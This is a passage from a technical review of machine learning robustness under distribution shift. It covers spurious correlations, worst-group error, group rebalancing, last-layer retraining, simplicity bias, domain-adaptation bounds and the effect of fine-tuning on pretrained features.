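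Full-sized networks can also reach perfect training accuracy and fail on new exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that are critical for memorising minority examples but barely matter for the majority. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models tuned in the usual way, on ordinary validation accuracy, often fitted every minority training example, but in several cases their worst-group accuracy on unseen data was below 10%.

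### When extra capacity helps again

In the synthetic data, making the model larger raised worst-group error only when the majority groups were large and the spurious feature was informative compared with the core feature. Changing either condition made larger models the better choice.

If half of the 3,000 examples are exceptions, a model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise 1,500 examples, compared with about 480 if it uses the core feature. If exceptions are rare but the spurious measurements are as noisy as the core ones, a model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise most of the exceptions and 16% of the majority, about 680 examples in total. In the experiments, small models did better than large ones only when the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core feature.

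Average error fell as models grew under every combination. A developer therefore cannot tell from average accuracy which situation applies, and measuring the two conditions requires knowing what the spurious feature is.

### Why discarding data worked better than upweighting

Upweighting loses its effect once a model fits all the training data, because a loss close to zero is still close to zero after multiplying it by 50. Sagawa and colleagues point out that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

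Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each of four groups, less than 5% of the data in total. Half of the remaining images are exceptions to the usual match between bird and background, so a model relying on the background would have to memorise half of the training set. Subsampling also removes majority examples that a model using the core feature would have had to memorise.

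With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic data. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network, trained on all the images with upweighting, had an average error of 11.3% and a worst-group error of 25.6%.

A strong ℓ2 penalty also helped large upweighted models, because it stopped them from reaching zero training error. It lowered their worst-group error and raised their average error, but had little effect on small models. Even with the penalty, a model too small to reach zero training error had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA.

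Subsampling by group requires someone to label the spurious feature in every training image. Developers who know only the class labels can instead balance the classes by discarding images from the larger one, but LaBonte, Hill and colleagues found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) that this can lower worst-group accuracy. It did so on Waterbirds, which has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, where balancing the classes also cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. On CelebA, the only very rare group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so discarding images from the larger class raised their share of the data and improved worst-group accuracy.

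The alternatives that keep all the data are to sample the smaller class more often or give its examples more weight. Both made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training runs on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted the few rare examples repeated in training. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to limit the drop, as did removing part of the larger class and then sampling the smaller one more often.

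Bayat and colleagues propose a method that keeps all the data and needs no group labels. They train two networks on random halves of the training set and record each one's predictions on the half it did not see. An example that the other network gets wrong is probably an exception to the spurious pattern, so the method raises the final model's loss on it. The method lowers the loss on examples that the other network gets right, so the final model gains less by learning the spurious feature. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments.

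### When the core feature is perfect

Sagawa and colleagues' count depends on the core feature being noisier than the spurious one. In many real tasks it is not. For example, an animal's shape determines what it is. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two reasons why models still use the background in such easy tasks.

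One is a "geometric skew". On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the weights that a linear classifier needs to separate the classes grow with the number of examples. The researchers suspect this is because larger samples contain harder examples. Because of this growth, fitting only the few exceptions with core features takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset with them. The solution with the smallest weights uses the background to classify the majority and the core features to classify the exceptions.

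Let $R$ be the norm needed for the exceptions alone divided by the norm needed for all the data, using only core features in both cases. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, the max-margin classifier gives it a weight $w$ with

$$1-2\sqrt R\;\le\; w\;\le\;\frac1R-1$$

If $R$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. The training examples nearest the boundary have a score of 1 for the correct class. Reversing the background lowers that score by $2w$, which is at least 1.2 here, so the score becomes negative and the prediction flips. If the groups are nearly balanced and $R$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the same reversal does not flip the prediction.

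The other cause, a "statistical skew", comes from the slowness of gradient descent. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the background equals it in a share $p$ of the examples. The max-margin classifier ignores the background. Training with the exponential loss does give it some weight $b$, because the majority pulls $b$ up with a force proportional to $p\,e^{-b}$ and the exceptions pull it down with a force proportional to $(1-p)\,e^{b}$. These balance when

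$$b=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.9$, the background weight settles at 1.10, while the core weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. With very small training steps, the core weight is about 6.4 after 1,000 units of time and 13.3 after a million, so halving the background's relative influence takes about a thousand times as much training. Early stopping preserves more of that influence, whereas in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments longer training caused the collapse.

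To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced dataset and then copied its majority examples until there were ten for every exception. Copying examples does not change which decision boundaries separate the data, so it adds no geometric skew. A fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 still relied more on the spurious feature after training on the copied data. The researchers also proved that linear models on these easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present.

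Neither skew requires a model to be far larger than its data, so shrinking a model until it can only just fit its training set would not remove them.

### Larger models under ordinary training

Sagawa and colleagues' main result does not apply directly when developers do not know the groups and so cannot upweight them. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the width and depth of several image and language networks under ordinary training. Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any setting. For networks trained from scratch, worst-group error stayed about the same as size increased. Pretrained networks improved with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, where the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had about 18% lower worst-group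 error than a pretrained ResNet18. Size made no clear difference on CelebA.

LaBonte and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with balanced classes and found a stronger benefit from size. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With the right balancing method, increasing size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12% among models that interpolated their training data, and by up to 40% among models that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models performed the same or worse, most clearly on CivilComments.

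Past the interpolation threshold, worst-group accuracy kept rising with model size on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell slightly on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest that the spurious features in the two image datasets may be less informative relative to the core features, in line with Sagawa and colleagues' second condition. Pretraining could have this effect, because a network that already represents birds well has a less noisy core feature, but these experiments do not test this.

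### Is the fault in the final layer?

A network can represent the core feature and still give it too little weight. Most classifiers end in a linear layer that turns the features from earlier layers into a score for each class. In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2021), Menon, Rawat and Kumar found that the bias against rare groups can lie almost entirely in this layer. In the earlier layers, the groups formed reasonably separate clusters, and the rare groups' final scores were shifted in a consistent direction.

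They proposed retraining only the final layer, for example on a subsampled dataset, or using a different decision threshold for each group. With either correction, adding complexity could reduce both worst-group and average error. The threshold method requires the spurious attribute of every new input, which for Waterbirds would mean identifying the background first.

Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment fits this account because they trained only the final layer, so all the harm must have arisen there. In their CelebA experiment, they trained the whole network, so the results don't show which layers caused the harm.

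In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on the matching background. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds cut out onto plain grey.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
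|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception recognised the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. Its errors on ordinary images came from giving the background too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting, is to train a network in the ordinary way, discard the final layer and fit a new one on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on both. They found that fitting the new layer on held-out data worked much better than reusing the training data, which Menon and colleagues had done.

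The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably taught them a good deal about birds. To see whether this mattered, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images whose top half was a simple digit and whose bottom half was the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Training a new final layer still recovered the core feature when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, a new final layer recovered all three kinds of core feature.

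Retraining the final layer sometimes helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, and it was unclear why. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that training collapses the features of each class into a single point, which would hide the exceptions, and that this does not happen to held-out images. Their measurements did not support this explanation, because the features did not collapse within the usual length of training.

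They found that most of the benefit comes from balancing the groups. Retraining on a held-out set with the same group balance as the training set did not improve on ordinary training, and methods that appeared to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. Correcting the problem in the final layer therefore takes little compute, but it still requires data in which the spurious feature is less useful.

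### Changing what the model learns to predict

An ordinary classifier learns which label is likely for an input. Once it can confidently classify the majority of training examples using a spurious feature, such as the background of an image, the loss on those examples is close to zero, and training on them does little more to teach it the core feature. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) studied generative classifiers as an alternative in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. A generative classifier learns how likely an input is for each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label. Because it has to model the whole image, it cannot learn only the background.

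For images, the researchers trained diffusion models. To classify an image, the method adds noise to it, has the network predict the noise given each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. For text, the method gives a language model each label followed by the comment and picks the label that makes the comment most probable. The researchers trained all models from scratch and chose settings by accuracy on in-distribution validation data, without using information about the groups or the shift.

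| Dataset | ID accuracy, ordinary | ID accuracy, generative | Accuracy under shift, ordinary | Accuracy under shift, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (worst group) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (worst region, later years) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
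| CivilComments (worst group) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

A control experiment on CivilComments supports the explanation that the objective matters. The researchers trained the same transformer with three objectives. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when it predicted the label alone, 35.4% when it predicted the text and then the label, and 61.4% when it predicted the text given the label. Learning to model text helped only when the model did so separately for each label.

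The gains come partly from training from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained network reached 74.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with ordinary training, and 92.9% after they retrained its final layer. Generative classifiers are also slow, because the image models make 100 noise predictions for each label. They are most attractive when nobody knows what the spurious feature is.

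Li and colleagues used a linear example to show when the generative method fails. When the core feature almost always agreed with the label, the method needed as few as 16 training examples to give the spurious feature almost no weight, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ID and minority-group data.

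Size affected the two kinds of classifier differently. Ordinary classifiers did not improve on Waterbirds or Camelyon17 when moving from ResNet50 to ResNet152, and on the satellite images only the step to ResNet101 helped. Larger generative classifiers did better on both in-distribution and shifted data for the satellite images and CivilComments. But on Camelyon17, a generative classifier did significantly better on the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting on limited training data.

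## Does the simplest model that fits the data carry over best?

Small networks, weight penalties and early stopping all push training towards simpler functions, and in the worst-group experiments this sometimes protected models from spurious features. Many functions fit any given training set, and they can give completely different outputs for inputs unlike those in it. Occam's razor is the old rule of choosing the simplest one. Some theorems support this rule, but each has conditions that a distribution shift can break.

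### A bound with a trade-off inside it

The best-known guarantee for error under a shift comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers a model chosen from a class of functions, such as all linear classifiers, or everything that a particular network can compute. For any function $h$ in the class,

$$\text{err}_T(h)\;\le\;\text{err}_S(h)+D+J$$

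Here $\text{err}_S$ and $\text{err}_T$ are the errors on the training (source) distribution and the target distribution. Any two functions in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. $D$ is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of functions, which is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence. $J$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single function in the class achieves.

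To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the function that achieves $J$. Wherever $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate is at most $D$ higher than their disagreement rate on the source. They can disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

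Suppose an email provider trains a spam filter on its current users' mail and then gives it to a new user. If the filter is wrong on 3% of current mail, and $D$ is 8% and $J$ is 4%, then it is wrong on at most 15% of the new user's mail.

A larger class has more pairs of functions, so $D$ can only grow or stay the same. It also has more candidates for $h^*$, so $J$ can only shrink or stay the same. This resembles the classical trade-off, with $J$ in the role of bias and $D$ in the role of variance. Unlike variance, $D$ does not shrink as the source training set grows, because it depends only on the class and the two distributions.

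In practice, the bound usually permits any error rate. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red, while in the target photographs it is always yellow. A good classifier should not fail because of this. But a flexible class contains a function that looks only at that pixel and a function that always gives the same answer. These two agree on every source photograph and disagree on every target photograph, so $D$ is 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. A large network can distinguish images from different hospitals or cameras just as easily.

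Some developers have tried to reduce $D$ by training networks to produce features that look the same in both domains. This can raise $J$. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the best achievable joint error was much higher with features trained this way than with features from an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50. Making the domains look the same had also removed information about the labels. Developers may not notice the rise in $J$, because estimating $D$ requires only unlabelled inputs, whereas measuring $J$ usually requires some labelled target data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out.

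*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gives a tighter bound for one trained classifier by replacing the worst pair of functions with that classifier and a single "critic". The critic is a linear function of the network's features, trained to agree with the classifier on the source and disagree with it on unlabelled target data. The bound is the source error, plus the increase in the critic's disagreement with the classifier from source to target, plus a term for limited samples. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, the last term is about 2.7 percentage points.

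On seven groups of image benchmarks, the bound held almost every time, and it still gave useful limits when accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. Earlier methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data were right on average but tended to be too optimistic, especially under large shifts. The weak point is the search for the critic, because a poor critic makes the classifier look safer than it is. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the existing training losses for this search can miss the critic with the largest discrepancy, and proposed a loss that avoids the problem.

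Rosenfeld and Garg's bound also assumes that the true labels disagree with the classifier no more than the critic does. They justify this by simplicity, arguing that if every reasonably simple function that fits the source labels implies a low target error, a low error is more likely than the true labels following a very complicated function.

### Functions that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes a preference for simplicity. They start from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030, and blue from then on. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally, but they imply different colors for emeralds in 2031.

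Goodman argued that whether "grue" (green until 2030, then blue) is more complicated than "green" depends on the language. We need a date to define "grue", but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) as basic words would need a date to define "green". We therefore can't use simplicity to choose between them until we fix a vocabulary.

Aaronson and colleagues fix it by assuming that inputs arrive as separate features. An object in the puzzle has two features, the time and whether it is an emerald. The "green" hypothesis uses one and the "grue" hypothesis uses both, so a learner that prefers fewer features picks "green".

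For the general case, suppose there are $n$ features and the true function depends on at most $k$ of them. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the functions allowed on $k$ features, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Take at least

$$m= C\,\frac{d+k\ln n}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

training examples, where $C$ is a constant. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class that uses at most $k$ features and fits all the examples has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the source. It also has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every target distribution in which the features that it uses, together with those that the true function uses, have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features can change in any way.

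This is because neither function depends on the other features, so the two disagree equally often on both distributions. An ordinary in-distribution guarantee therefore also holds for the target distribution. The number of candidate features has little effect on this guarantee, since going from 1,000 to a million only doubles the term $k\ln n$.

A model that fits the training data can fail on the target data even if the features that the true function uses keep their distribution. For example, suppose the true label is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. The function that outputs $x_1$ when $x_2$ is 0, and the opposite of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is 1, fits the training data perfectly. If $x_2$ is always 1 in the target data, this function is always wrong, even if the distribution of $x_1$ is unchanged. A learner that prefers fewer features would reject this function, but the theorem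 covers every function with up to $k$ features. A developer can check whether the features that a trained model uses keep their distribution, but usually doesn't know which features the true function uses, and so can test only part of the condition.

The match does not have to be exact. If any set of values of the relevant features that has a probability of at least $\epsilon$ in the target data was at least $r$ times as probable in training as in the target data, the same guarantee takes roughly $1/r$ times as many examples, or ten times as many if $r$ is 0.1. If no function in the class fits the labels perfectly, sparsity removes $D$ but not $J$, the joint error from Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The guaranteed error then becomes $(\text{opt}+J)/r+\epsilon$, where opt is the lowest achievable source error.

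The guarantee also requires more examples if the relevant information lies in a few combinations of features rather than a few individual ones, as it may after the first layer of a neural network. Aaronson and colleagues proved a version for this case, but the number of examples grows in proportion to $n$ instead of its logarithm, and they showed that this is unavoidable.

They tested the idea on US census data from 2024, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regression on people in California and tested it on people in Texas. They varied the strength of an ℓ1 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values, which set many of the 711 weights to exactly zero. They measured accuracy as the average of the accuracies on the two income classes.

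| Features with a nonzero weight | Validation accuracy, California | Accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Error in Texas follows a U-shaped curve as the number of features grows, and it is lowest with fewer features than in California. Models with very few features underfit in both states. Choosing the model by California validation accuracy lowers Texas accuracy by only about 0.6 points from its peak. With almost no regularization penalty, Texas accuracy falls more than nine points from its peak while California accuracy barely changes, so validation on California data would not reveal the loss.

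Some of the features that entered the model after about the first 100 have distributions that differ more between the two states. The researchers present this only as an association, because they compared features one at a time and the theorem concerns the features' joint distribution.

### Assuming that the truth is simple

Sparsity and the size of the weights are two measures of simplicity. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a diffusion model to draw circles that varied in background colour, foreground colour and size, which gave eight combinations. The 200,000 training images covered only four of these combinations, and the model drew the other four correctly.

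To find out why, they replaced the images with points near the corners of a cube and trained a small network to output whatever point it received. The training covered only points near four of the corners, but the network also gave the right output near the other four. They then forced other networks to fit the same four corners but give altered outputs at the rest. These networks had larger weights, so by this measure the network that generalised was the simplest.

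The task favours this result because copying the input is about as simple as a function can be, and the altered versions were made by adding distortions to it. The experiment shows how a preference for simplicity can fill in missing combinations, but not how often the true function in a real task is the simplest one that fits the data.

Ge and colleagues' theory takes that as an assumption. Among all parameter settings that fit the source distribution perfectly, the true one is the simplest. The estimator minimises the training loss plus a penalty on complexity, such as the sum of squared weights. If every rival is more complex than the truth by at least a gap $\Delta$, the excess error on the target data is, up to a constant factor, at most

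$$\frac{\ln n}{n}\left(a+\frac{b}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is now the number of examples. The term $a$ is the cost of the covariate shift. In linear regression it is the sum of the ratios of target to training variance, the same ratios that determined the error in Tripuraneni and colleagues' formula. The second term is the cost of telling the truth from its rivals, and halving the gap quadruples it.

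If rivals can be almost as simple as the truth, the theory instead requires them to have almost the same parameters. Within a certain range, a rival that is more complex by $\Delta$ must have parameters within a distance $\Delta^\tau$ of the true ones, where $\tau$ is at least 9. This is demanding, since $\Delta=0.5$ and $\tau=9$ allow a distance of only 0.002. The theory also assumes fewer parameters than examples, so it does not cover networks that interpolate.

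### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

A learner that prefers simple functions will prefer a simple spurious feature to a complicated core feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows how strong this tendency can be. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

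In one dataset, each image had a handwritten zero or one at the top and a photograph of a car or truck at the bottom. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet50, classified the images perfectly. Their accuracy didn't change when the researchers shuffled the photographs among the images, but it fell to chance when they shuffled the digits. At least one of the networks could learn to classify the photographs, since it reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

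On synthetic data, a network 2,000 units wide used one linear feature and ignored 249 slab features, each of which also predicted the label perfectly. An ℓ2 penalty, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a change of optimiser did not change this. Averaging several independently trained networks didn't either, because they all ignored the same features.

The preference can also hurt in-distribution accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while every slab feature still allowed 100%. With learning rates, batch sizes and weight penalties tuned, the networks used only the linear feature and reached about 95% on test data. Most of them fitted more than 99% of the training examples, so they had memorised many of the ambiguous ones. Sagawa and colleagues' large models also memorised the exceptions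 in Waterbirds.

The theorem on sparse functions does not rule out this failure. A network that uses only the digit relies on few features and fits all the training data, but the theorem covers this network only on target distributions where digits and vehicles occur together as they did in training. Distributions in which the spurious correlation breaks do not meet this condition.

These datasets are artificial, and a digit pasted above a truck is a much easier shortcut than most. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers relied on such datasets because they had no rigorous general definition of a feature. They defined features for networks with one hidden layer and established that these networks have the bias. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data are usually the simpler ones, but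 they do not test this. The hypothesis is plausible for a grass background and less so for an animal's colour.

### A window of data sizes

Simplicity can lead to the core feature or away from it, depending on what else is available and how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe both cases with one formula. They treat learning as compression. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of $N$ examples to a person who already has the inputs. They can first send a model, at a cost of $L$ bits, and then send whatever the model fails to predict, at an average cost of $c$ bits per label. The total is

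$$L+N\,c$$

The best compressor uses the model with the shortest total code length, $L + cN$, where $N$ is the number of labels. A simple model has a small fixed length $L$, and an accurate one has a small length per label, $c$. With little data, $L$ matters most, so the simple model gives the shorter total. With enough data, the accurate model does, however complex it is. The two totals are equal when $N$ equals the difference in $L$ divided by the difference in $c$.

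Suppose we have three models for recognising birds. The first uses only the background, and the second uses the bird. The third uses the bird and also identifies which camera took the picture from fine details in the image. The camera is a clue to the species because each camera covers a place with its own mix of birds.

| Model | Fixed cost (bits) | Cost per label (bits) | Total for 1,000 images | Total for 10,000 | Total for 200,000 |
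|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.8 | **900** | 8,100 | 160,100 |
| Bird | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1,300 | **4,000** | 61,000 |
| Bird and camera | 10,000 | 0.2 | 10,200 | 12,000 | **50,000** |

Balancing simplicity against fit favors the background model up to 1,800 images, the bird model from there to 90,000, and the camera model beyond that. Only the bird model would keep its accuracy with new cameras and new backgrounds. There must therefore be enough data to rule out the shortcut, but not so much that a complex cue about the environment is favored instead.

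To test this, Marty and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was at least 5. The images came from two environments. In the first, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the second the colours were reversed.

In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so colour alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, leaving about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. The digit's shape always predicted the label correctly. Networks relied on colour when trained on small samples and on shape when trained on larger ones.

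In the other experiment, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless for predicting the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 50 random patterns belonging to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour without error. Reliance on shape rose with the amount of data, peaked and then fell as the networks learned the patterns. In-distribution accuracy can keep improving as reliance on shape falls, so a validation set from the same two environments would favour the fragile solution that uses the patterns and colour.

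The researchers also predicted where the switches would occur. They estimated each model's fixed complexity penalty from the extra loss a network incurs while it is still learning a feature, so a feature counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. Across different noise levels and numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks switched away from colour sooner when the colours were noisier, and switched away from shape later when there were more patterns.

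The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the images were simple because the cost estimates require training a new network at many data sizes. The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses separate features, whereas real networks moved gradually from one to another. A developer with a real dataset could not easily calculate the window.

It is also unclear whether larger networks trained by gradient descent always switch to the more complex feature. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% feature, learning a slab feature would have saved about 0.1 bits per label, so a perfect compressor would have switched once it had ten examples for every extra bit of complexity. The networks did not switch, although they learned the slab features from the same amount of data when the linear feature was absent. Either there were too few examples to make up for the extra complexity,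 or training got stuck on the simple solution.

Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can act as a regulariser. More data can therefore reduce OOD accuracy in a second way, besides the storage of noisy labels in nuisance features. Discarding data is a crude remedy, though, because it also makes the model more likely to rely on the simple shortcut. Their formula suggests that adding more varied environments is a better remedy for the shortcut. This raises the loss per label from using the spurious feature, so the model switches to the core feature sooner.

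### Does Occam's razor come with a guarantee?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that researchers use "simplicity" to mean two different things, and that only one of them comes with a guarantee.

Classical learning theory is about simple classes of models. A class has a guaranteed limit on the gap between training error and true error if and only if its capacity, measured by VC dimension, is finite, and the guarantee gets stronger as the capacity gets smaller. A class made up entirely of complicated functions has the same guarantee as a class of simple functions with the same capacity. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single adjustable number, $\alpha$, but together they have infinite VC dimension, so they have no such guarantee.

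This guarantee is not useful for a model that interpolates noisy data. If 10% of labels are wrong at random in both the training set and new data, even the best possible classifier has an error of 10% on new data. An interpolating model has a training error of zero, so its error on new data is at least 10 points higher, no matter how many training examples there are.

Newer explanations of why such models still predict well therefore rely on a preference for simple individual models. Belkin stresses smoothness or small norms, and Wilson stresses short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no comparable theorem links these properties to low error on new data, and that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, which is Goodman's point about "green" and "grue". Calling a small norm "simple" presents a substantive assumption about the task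 as a general rule of method.

The compression bound that Wilson cites seems to be a counterexample, since it applies to an individual model. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that bounds of this type are tight only if the models that fit the data compress well under a code chosen in advance, which is an assumption about the task. I think they are right about why such bounds are tight, but that the bound is still useful. If a trained network does compress to 10,000 bits under such a code, its guarantee holds, whatever the reason it compresses. We still lack an explanation of why networks trained on real data compress so well.

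The classical guarantee also stops applying under a distribution shift. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem restores part of it for a class of functions, those that use at most $k$ features. Because the guarantee covers a class, it avoids the main objection, but someone has to supply the right list of features. Ge and colleagues assume that the true model is the simplest one that fits, a step that Sterkenburg and colleagues say lacks an argument. Marty and colleagues make the choice of language explicit by measuring complexity as how quickly a particular network learns a feature. A network with a different design or pretraining would rank the same features differently.

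Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the preference for simplicity. The first is that the world is simple, which they find too strong an assumption to explain much. The second is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The third is to defend the preference one domain at a time. For images, Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that photographs have a specific statistical structure that deep networks are well suited to exploit. In the same year, Teney, Jiang and colleagues traced the simplicity bias to the ReLU function and found that this bias suits image classification but not learning from tables of data.

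## What does fine-tuning do to a pretrained model's robustness?

Most deployed models now start from a pretrained network, which has already learned features from a large and varied dataset. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, which become the ID data. Whether the network underfits or overfits then depends largely on how much fine-tuning changes it. A network that hardly changes may do the new task badly, while one that changes a lot may lose abilities that the fine-tuning examples don't require.

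### How a new final layer distorts old features

A new task usually has its own labels, so the network needs a new final layer. Developers can train only that layer (linear probing) or every layer (full fine-tuning). *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared the two on ten distribution shifts. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate on ID data and less accurate on OOD data.

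A network with three weights shows how this happens. It predicts $v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, where $v$ is the new final layer and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pretrained features, both equal to 1. The true label is $2x_1+2x_2$, so the features are perfect and $v$ only has to reach 2. But $x_2$ is always zero in the fine-tuning data.

Suppose $v$ starts at zero and all three weights train together in very small steps. Since $x_2$ is zero in the training data, $b_2$ stays at 1. Each step changes $v$ in proportion to $b_1$, and $b_1$ in proportion to $v$, which keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ at its starting value of 1. Training ends when $vb_1=2$, at $v\approx1.25$ and $b_1\approx1.60$. The model fits every training example, but for the new input (0, 1) it predicts 1.25 instead of 2. The prediction is too low because the final layer adapted to a feature that grew for familiar inputs and stayed the same for unfamiliar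 ones.

Stopping early does not help, because $v$ climbs from 0 to 1.25 during training, so the prediction for (0, 1) is even worse at every earlier step. Linear probing gives $v=2$, which is right for all inputs.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general result for two-layer linear networks whose training inputs don't cover every direction. With good pretrained features, the OOD error of full fine-tuning stays above a fixed level throughout training. As the features approach the ideal ones, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. When the features are imperfect, linear probing does worse than full fine-tuning on ID data, because no final layer can fit the task exactly with these features.

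Their remedy is to find a good final layer by linear probing, then start full fine-tuning from it. In the small example, the error is already zero when the second stage begins, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. The method takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, average of six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
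| OOD, average of ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
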